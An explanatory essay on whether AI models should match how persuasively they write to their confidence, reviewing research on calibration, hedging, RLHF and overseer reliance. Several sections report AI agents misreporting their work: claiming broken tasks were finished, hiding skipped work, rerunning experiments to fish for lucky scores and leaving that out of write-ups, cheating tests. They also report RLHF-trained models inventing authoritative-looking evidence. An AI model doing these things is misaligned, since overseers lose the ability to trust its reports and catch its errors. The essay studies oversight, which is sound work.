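# Should uncertain AI models write less persuasively so that overseers catch their errors?

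## What would it mean for a model to write less persuasively when it is unsure?

Large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, now answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An overseer still has to decide whether to accept what they produce. The overseer is usually a person, but sometimes another model acting on a person's behalf.

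Under a proposal called confidence-matched writing, a model would write more persuasively the more confident it is in a claim, so that overseers can recognize doubtful claims and check them. Overseers don't have time to check everything, and often have little besides the model's own prose to help them choose what to check. Prose that sounds equally sure throughout doesn't help them choose.

### The overseer's problem

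The difficulty is plainest in software, because coding agents (models that edit files and run commands on a developer's behalf) can produce more code than people can read. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use these agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% often saw agents report work as finished when parts were missing or broken. These figures reflect developers' impressions, and the sample was not meant to represent the profession.

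In a laboratory study with similar results, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and planted errors in its work. Some of these errors broke a requirement or caused a failure in an unusual case, but the code still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants missed 43 of 71 of these errors, and in 34 of the 43 cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

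*The End of Code Review* (2026) calls the usual arrangement, in which an agent writes code and a person reviews it, a dead end. It argues that the reviewer approves because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. It proposes a second agent as reviewer, with people stepping in only when agents flag uncertainty or a change crosses a risk threshold. This relies heavily on the flags, because no person would look at a faulty change below the threshold unless an agent flagged it.

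### Three versions of one bug report

"Write less persuasively when unsure" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and the owner asks a coding agent to find out why. The agent's best guess, at 40% confidence, is a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two processes gets there first. Its main evidence is a single order that turns up in the logs of two worker processes. An agent with no particular care for how sure it sounds might report:

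> The double charges come from a race condition in the order queue. Two workers claim the same order within milliseconds of each other, as the logs for order 4417 show, and each one charges the card. Adding a lock to the queue fixes the problem.

Nothing here tells the owner that the diagnosis is more likely wrong than right.

The simplest change is for the model to say how sure it is. It keeps the report as it stands and adds a line:

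> I am about 40% confident in this diagnosis.

The prose still argues at full strength, with a number beside it that pulls the other way.

Confidence-matched writing changes the prose itself, claim by claim:

> The log shows 31 double charges since Tuesday. One of the affected orders, 4417, appears in two workers' logs. They may have claimed it at the same moment, but I have not reproduced that, and a retry after a timeout could leave the same trace. A lock on the queue would prevent simultaneous claims but might not prevent a double charge caused by a retry.

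The agent still states the number of double charges plainly because it read that number directly from the log. It expresses doubt about the diagnosis, and it drops the detail about milliseconds because it never had grounds for it.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, come closest to stating this version. They want a model to state each claim as decisively as its confidence in that claim allows, and they suggest that it can do so by flagging a single line of code or a single date. They also explain that more hedging doesn't help by itself, because readers can't tell which claim to doubt when a model hedges everything equally. Hedges are useful to the extent that they coincide with the actual errors.

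The most radical reading asks the model to make a weaker case than it could:

> It might be something to do with the order queue. A lock could possibly help.

Here the agent has held back order 4417 so that the owner won't find a 40% guess convincing. One reason to do this is that a skilled arguer can make a poor guess look good just by choosing and arranging true evidence. But order 4417 was also the quickest thing for the owner to look up, and now the owner doesn't know about it.

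An article from the business school MIT Sloan describes "persuasion bombing", in which a model responds to a person's checking with escalating rhetoric until the person gives in. The article recommends asking for neutral, academic answers instead of confident, narrative ones. This may well reduce the pressure on the person, but it applies whether or not the model is sure, so it doesn't show an overseer which answers need checking.

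### Persuasive is not the same as clear

Persuasiveness is how much a text inclines its reader to accept its claims. Clarity is how easily the reader can tell what those claims are and what they are based on. The confidence-matched bug report is clearer than the original and less persuasive about the race condition. The deliberately weak report is also less persuasive, but only because it is vague.

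*Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, an essay on the poor prose of coding agents, makes a related distinction between articulacy, which is writing precisely and readably, and truthfulness, which is accurately reporting what the model found. It criticizes the agents for inventing jargon, changing the names of things from one line to the next, and using shorthand that only the model could decode. A model that wrote like this whenever it was unsure would be less persuasive, but its overseer would also have a harder time finding its mistakes. The essay says articulacy helps oversight because people will need models to explain what other models are doing.

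A commenter under the essay objects that clarity does not favour truth. When the truth is unwelcome, a model can state either the truth or a comfortable falsehood clearly, and whichever is easier to accept will score better on a test of clarity. The objection seems right, but it supports measuring accuracy separately, not writing less clearly.

Persuasiveness is a poor guide to truth. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models are effective at promoting both truth and falsehood. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) summarises experiments on political issues in which the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

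### What the model's numbers show and what its prose conveys

Where would a figure like 40% come from? Model confidence is the probability of being right that can be read from a model's internal probabilities, from repeated samples or from a separate self-report. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, read off the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A to D. Free text needs another method. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the rate at which fresh responses to the same request do not contradict a claim. With $N$ fresh responses $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, the confidence in claim $a$ is

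$$\text{conf}(a) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_n \text{ contradicts } a]$$

If the shop's agent investigated from scratch ten times and six of the reports contradicted the race condition diagnosis, its confidence in that diagnosis would be 40%. Strictly, this measures how consistently the model makes a claim, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%.

Readers normally don't see these numbers, so they judge confidence from markers in the text. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) divides these markers into two kinds. Explicit markers state confidence in words or figures, such as "I'm very sure that" or "Confidence: 25%". Implicit markers convey it through tone, detail, length or polish. Some models in the study backed up trivia answers with invented memories, such as having seen the film on the big screen. The milliseconds in the first bug report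 also convey confidence, but less obviously. Adding "40%" to that report changes an explicit marker but leaves all the implicit ones in place.

Explicit markers are not reliable either, even in much newer models. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence, measured by repeated sampling, over the sentences that contained it. They then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction for GPT-5 was off by an average of 0.11 within the same set of questions and 0.26 on a different set. So a reader who learns how much confidence GPT-5's "probably" indicates in one subject can't safely assume it indicates the same in another.

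This may be partly due to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train models towards outputs that people rate highly. People compare several outputs and pick the one they prefer. Developers typically train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model over many rounds towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This rewards whatever the raters liked, and a rater who cannot verify an answer must judge it mostly by how it looks. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that because people prefer long, detailed explanations, RLHF may produce explanations that are too convincing, but they did not test this hypothesis.

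### Calibrated, and still unable to tell right from wrong

Confidence, whether a model's or a reader's, can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When confidence is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims held at 70% are true. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

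Yona and colleagues point out that if a source is right 60% of the time and its confidence is always 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not discriminate at all between right and wrong answers. Suppose two overseers, Anna and Ben, read the same ten answers from a model. Anna reads them in prose that sounds the same throughout, and she knows from experience that the model is right about six times in ten. Ben reads them in confidence-matched prose.

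| Answer | Correct? | Anna's confidence | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | Right | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | Right | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | Right | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | Wrong | 60% | 80% |
| 6 | Right | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | Right | 60% | 40% |
| 8 | Wrong | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | Wrong | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | Wrong | 60% | 40% |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Anna gives all ten of her answers 60% confidence, and six are right. Ben gives five answers 80% confidence and gets four right, and he gives the other five 40% and gets two right. Anna's AUC is 0.5 because she gives every answer the same confidence. Ben is more confident in the right answer in 12 of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, equally confident in 10 and less confident in 2. Counting each tie as half, his AUC is about 0.71.

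Suppose Anna and Ben each have time to check five answers, and a check always shows whether an answer is correct. Anna has to choose at random, so on average she finds two of the four errors. Ben checks the five he doubts and finds three.

A false acceptance occurs when the overseer accepts a wrong output, and a false rejection occurs when the overseer rejects a correct one. Overreliance means accepting outputs more often than their accuracy warrants, as Anna would if she accepted all ten. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, who train models to convey the right degree of confidence, rank false acceptance as the worst outcome and false rejection as the second worst. That ranking makes sense for the shop. A needless second look at a correct diagnosis takes about an hour, while a wrong diagnosis that the owner accepts leaves customers paying again for a fault everyone thought was fixed.

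Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' default explanations managed 0.59 to 0.60. The models are long out of date and most of the readers lacked expertise, so the exact figures no longer apply, but the study shows that a model can have useful information about its own errors that doesn't appear in its prose.

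### Two conditions

The proposal works only if the model is less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. Yona and colleagues, reviewing published results on realistic factual questions, find AUC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Values in that range are high enough for confidence to help direct overseers' attention, but too low for it to flag every error. In answer 5 in the table, for example, the model is wrong but confident, so no version of the proposal would add a hedge. Overseers may even trust that answer more because the answers around it are hedged.

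A write-up can also omit a problem that the model could have reported. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay about working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes write-ups that convinced reviewing models of achievements that didn't exist. Yet when its author asked the model directly whether it had completed its instructions, the answer was usually an immediate no. This is one heavy user's experience, mostly on very hard tasks, but it suggests that some overselling is a fault of reporting, which different writing could fix.

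The other condition is that the overseer responds to doubt by checking. If Ben simply rejected the five answers he doubts, he would throw away answers 6 and 7, which were right, and still accept answer 5. The overseer also has to be able to check. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's confidence, people got better at judging which answers to trust but answered no more questions correctly, because they had no knowledge of their own to draw on.

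Awareness of risk also doesn't reliably make people review more carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

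In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. Overall, a visible failure earlier in the session made no difference to how many hidden defects they caught later. Timing may have mattered, however. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, the effect of a warning fades quickly, and a hedge on the doubtful claim itself should help more than a general caution at the top of the report.

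## Why do models sound convincing when they are wrong?

Left to themselves, models rarely mark their doubtful claims. A common explanation is RLHF, which rewards whatever raters approve of.

### How approval comes to reward a convincing mistake

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes the problem in terms of three rewards, which are numerical scores for an output.

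The true reward, $R^*$, is what developers want the model to earn. For a question with a right answer, it is 1 if the model is correct and 0 if it isn't. Determining it can take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of one person with limited time. Even this verdict is too slow and costly to collect for every output during training, so developers use an automatic proxy, $R^{\text{train}}$, usually a reward model.

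The model learns only from the proxy. Suppose the online shop's coding agent writes two reports during training with the same wrong diagnosis. One cites a log entry, and the other admits that the agent hasn't reproduced the fault. A rater who can't run the code prefers the report with the log entry. The reward model learns to score such reports higher, and the next round of training makes the agent more likely to write them. The training signal doesn't reflect that both diagnoses were wrong.

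Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this incentive can be. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, and let $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that raters approve. Then

$$\text{approval} = p \, a_{\text{right}} + (1-p) \, a_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 55%. If its wrong answers become convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them, overall approval rises to 65%. To reach 65% through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 83% of the time. Turning a wrong answer into a right one adds only the difference between the two approval rates, so accuracy raises approval least when raters are worst at telling right answers from wrong ones.

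### What happened when people checked the answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training like this makes a model more misleading even when nobody intends it to. They used two tasks for which they could compute the true reward. In QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's official tests (34 on average). The models were Llama 2 7B and Deepseek-Coder 7B, which were small even at the time.

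For QuALITY, the researchers trained with two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this task. The other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the outputs of two models. For APPS, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people check programs. People mostly wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore gave full reward to any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward matched human verdicts better than true correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49), and almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (0.63).

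The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. On QuALITY, 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

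| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but the rate of false acceptances rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward, 23.5 on QuALITY with the general reward, and 18.3 on APPS. The researchers calculated these rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed.

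An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. In that row, the error rate also rose much more than approval did. Since correctness hardly changed, the evaluators must have rejected more correct answers as well as accepted more wrong ones. They put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes both times, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests.

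The evaluators' written reasons help explain what changed. The QuALITY model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later ones could look authoritative. One argument about academic publishing included economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Before RLHF, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, arguments defended one answer throughout, picked out passages that seemed to support it and made subtler errors about cause and effect.

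The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on the three to five tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed them all. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The model's program for the same problem before RLHF was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the official tests and was laid out clearly enough for evaluators to find the fault easily. All these tactics work through implicit markers such as detail, consistency and apparent sophistication, without needing a phrase like "I'm certain".

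As a control, the researchers repeated the training with the true reward, which was for correctness, and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the 250 problems per task. Correctness improved, and false acceptances rose much less than with the proxy. On APPS, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. On QuALITY, the reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so its arguments remained unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure".

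However, the whole study is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). After fixing the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims, though they acknowledge that their own evidence is not comprehensive. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the critique reports that Wen defends the setup as realistic.

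The proxy looks very easy to exploit, at least on APPS, because a program could fail almost every official test and still earn full marks. The results show how badly a model trained on a weak reward can mislead careful people, but they are weak evidence of how much ordinary commercial training misleads people.

### Raters dislike doubt more than they like certainty

Wen and colleagues did not study hedges, but Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) did in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They asked nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, as they stood in 2023, 284 multiple-choice questions each. With no special instructions, the models used wording that signalled certainty or doubt in only about 5% of answers.

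Across prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, a level of certainty or both, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for those that expressed doubt and 75% for random guessing among the four options. So the wording gave some indication of whether an answer was correct, but answers that expressed certainty were right only slightly more than half the time.

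Zhou and colleagues then tested how people respond to such wording. They showed 25 participants questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with the first few words of a reply from an imaginary AI called Marvin. Without seeing the actual answer, participants had to decide whether to rely on Marvin or look the capital up later. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the reply began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it began plainly, with words like "The answer is". When it began with doubt, they chose to look the capital up about 90% of the time. A model can therefore sound sure just by leaving out the hedge, as the models in the study did in nearly all their ordinary answers.

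In a longer version, three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. In one group, Marvin expressed certainty only when right and doubt only when wrong, and participants made the best decision 97% of the time.

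In another group, Marvin gave five confidently worded wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants made good decisions 76% of the time in the rounds with misleading wording and 86% of the time in the reliable rounds, so they never fully recovered. A third group saw five right answers with needless hedges and made good decisions 66% of the time in the misleading rounds but 98% of the time in the reliable ones. False confidence therefore seems to have done more lasting harm than needless hedging, though the groups were small and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

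RLHF may be why the models tend not to hedge. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training. The versions from before RLHF expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version from after it expressed certainty more often than doubt. They also tested how an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored different ways to begin an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt scored −1.86.

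The data behind that reward model showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters favoured plain statements, which readers take as confident anyway, over both hedged and emphatic ones.

These percentages can't show that raters disliked doubt itself. If models hedge more on weak answers, raters may have been rejecting the weak answers. The reward model's scores are better evidence because the openings it scored contained no answer to judge. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports the same bias in newer reward models. Their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty. A model trained on such a reward can get a lower score for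 hedging even when its answer is right. The bias may be partly fixable, since a correction described in the paper reduced it in every reward model tested.

### When agents report on their own work

An agent that works for hours also has to report what it did. The evidence on these reports is more recent but thinner.

In the Redwood Research essay, written from personal experience in April 2026, the author reports virtually never seeing an agent say that it might have done a poor job. In one case, a script that an agent ran to set up new machines failed with errors, but the agent reported the task as done. In another, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The agent wrote the new functions but left the program using the old ones, and called this an "additive approach". The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed.

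When the agents did mention gaps, they often put them in a limitations section, worded so that a reader wouldn't realise they had simply skipped part of the job. The author suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded agents for leaving out the risky parts without saying so. The author gave a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year.

The research group Epoch AI was better able to check its agents' write-ups, because it could compare them with the agents' actual scores and transcripts of their work. In one evaluation, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), it gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips each and asked them to invent a new method for training models. Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method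 achieved no gain.

Both agents repeated near-identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the scores, while Sol left them out of its own. Both agents described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

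This measurement covers only two agents on one research problem, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. It does show that the agents' own transcripts already contained the reason for doubt. The agents could have matched the write-up to that doubt just by reporting that part of the score might be luck.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider where this could lead if AI agents take over much of the research on making AI safe. They argue that training on human approval will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

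Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, half of them easy to spot and half hard. Reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 5 easy mistakes and 45 hard ones remain. The agent now makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers would miss most of them. The error rate can therefore fall while the remaining errors are harder to find on average. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes unlike any a human would make, which reviewers may not think to look for.

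They argue that mistakes concentrate where reviewers fail to look, but they did not measure this. They cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These figures support the worry about false reports, but don't show whether reviewers are likely to miss the places where mistakes occur. The closest to direct evidence is Wen and colleagues' finding that wrong programs made fewer of the errors people usually check for, but the training in that study is disputed.

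### Do newer models still sound as sure when they are wrong?

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whatever wording they used.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest later test of unprompted wording in *Wrong with Confidence*. They put 142 factual questions to five models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question in full and again without a crucial detail, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". Two raters recorded whether the answers contained hedges such as "I think" or "might".

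The models' wording was only a weak guide to whether their answers were right, with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. When a detail was missing, they asked for it about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but they hedged their wrong answers about as often as when nothing was missing.

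The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The researchers asked for concise answers and used the lowest reasoning settings available, which may have made hedging rarer.

More reasoning may do little to make models sound less certain when they are wrong. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and used another model to score how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.67 on legal questions, where it was right 76% of the time, and 0.68 on a very hard set of expert questions, where it was right 6% of the time. These scores describe the reasoning rather than the final answers. Reasoning training alone did not bring the wording closer to the models'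 internal confidence, and prompts that had helped other models mostly did not help these.

Two other studies point to problems with how models judge themselves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in a user's answers. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it was the model's own. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) covered 30 models and found that their stated confidence was only weakly related to their internal confidence. Models trained to follow instructions often reported higher confidence and were less well calibrated. This fits the idea that later training contributes to the problem, although in some cases these models' stated confidence followed their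 internal confidence more closely.

Results for flagship models are more mixed. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several of them a chart-reading quiz and asked for their confidence out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an average confidence of 97.8 and got 84.3% right, while Claude Fable 5 reported an average of 89.3 and got 97.1% right.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to identify who wrote anonymous texts. In this test, too, the newest Claude models tend to understate their confidence. Only 0.3% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers and 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more, compared with 5.1% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43%, although it was right 5% of the time.

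Models can also put this information into words when asked. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) asked models questions about videos and told them to give a definite answer, give a marked guess, or decline. GPT-6.1 Terra was right in 92.3% of its definite answers and 65.5% of its guesses, and every model that guessed at least 20 times showed a gap of at least 16 points. All three tests asked for a confidence rating or a marked guess, but the overseer of a coding agent usually gets what the agent writes without being asked for either.

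## Do readers reject more wrong answers when the wording signals doubt?

Readers reject more of a model's wrong answers when it volunteers its doubts, but they still accept many. In an experiment with 404 people, readers accepted about half of the wrong answers that opened with a clear hedge. They also rejected a few more right answers when the model hedged.

Hedges seemed to have a much larger effect in the capital-city game, but participants there never saw Marvin's answer, and choosing to look it up later took no effort. A reader who already has a complete answer, with an explanation and links, has less reason to look elsewhere.

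### Random hedges on medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested that more realistic situation with people in the United States. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resource they liked. The researchers chose questions whose answers most people wouldn't know and a search engine wouldn't give directly.

Three of the four groups also saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search assistant. The researchers collected its answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were right and four were wrong, so a participant who always agreed with the system would score 50%.

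These three groups saw the same answers with different opening words. In one group, every answer began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one.

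| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Used their own web search | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% | – |

The percentages are estimates from statistical models that account for differences between participants and between questions, so they aren't exactly consistent with each other. The agreement figure for the group with no AI shows how often people reached the system's answer without seeing it.

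First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9, and both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, and neither was significant.

The people with no AI were the most accurate, and they were faster than the group that saw unhedged answers (1.57 minutes per question against 2.13). So the first-person hedges mostly undid harm that the system had caused. This result depends on how often the system was wrong. A system that was right 95% of the time would presumably beat a quick web search, leaving hedges much less harm to undo.

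First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. One participant found it "very non-committal" and felt unable to trust it. Such distrust is reasonable when a system is wrong half the time, but a company competing for users might see it as a reason to remove the hedges.

### Wrong answers rejected, and right ones too

Because these were yes-or-no questions, anyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one. Kim and colleagues could therefore measure false acceptances on the questions the system got wrong and false rejections on those it got right. This analysis was exploratory, so its figures are less reliable than the main results.

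| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers in the group with no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Unhedged answers in the first-person group | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Hedged answers in the first-person group | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Unhedged answers in the impersonal group | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Hedged answers in the impersonal group | 83.1% | 48.0% |

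People in the group that saw no hedges accepted about two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers. Other participants accepted 48% of wrong answers with a first-person hedge and 52% of those with an impersonal one. People without AI got about 35% of the same questions wrong, so readers did worse with a hedged wrong answer than with no AI answer.

Hedges also led readers to reject correct answers. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised readers' accuracy by 15.2 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the system was right. Since the system was right half the time, the net gain was only about 2 points.

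With a more accurate system, the same hedges would do harm. If the system had been right 80% of the time and readers had reacted in the same way, the change in accuracy would have been

$$0.2 \times 15.2 - 0.8 \times 11.7 \approx -6.3 \text{ points}$$

The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a loss of about 0.7 points. Adding hedges at random to a mostly accurate model's answers is therefore a bad idea, and the proposal depends on hedges coinciding with errors.

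### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

The two kinds of hedge seem to have worked differently. Impersonal hedges reduced agreement more with the answers they introduced. People who saw them agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with 79.5% and 73.4%, and the difference was not significant. Yet only the first-person group was significantly more accurate overall than the group that saw no hedges.

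This may be because reading "I'm not sure" on some answers made people warier of the others as well, while "It's not clear" affected only the answer that followed. When a wrong answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of those questions right, compared with about 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges.

Participants' explanations fit this reading. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group cited limitations of the system, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). Someone who thinks the system is limited has reason to doubt all of its answers, not just its answer to one hard question.

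General wariness was useful in this experiment because half the answers were wrong. With a more reliable model, an overseer who has time to check only a few claims would probably do better if the wording cast doubt only on the uncertain claims. Impersonal wording may be better at that.

Impersonal hedges may also have made readers trust the unhedged answers around them more. Readers who saw impersonal hedges agreed with unhedged answers 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for readers who saw no hedges. The two figures come from separate analyses and the gap is small, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

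### Wording that follows the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers of default explanations were much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. They tried to narrow that gap by changing the explanations so that the wording signaled how confident the model was.

In this second round, 179 of the study's 301 participants read explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest were about nine words and gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

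Readers' confidence was lowest when the wording was "not sure", higher for "somewhat sure" and highest for "sure", whichever model had written the explanation.

Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Both figures are close to chance (0.5), probably because the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence.

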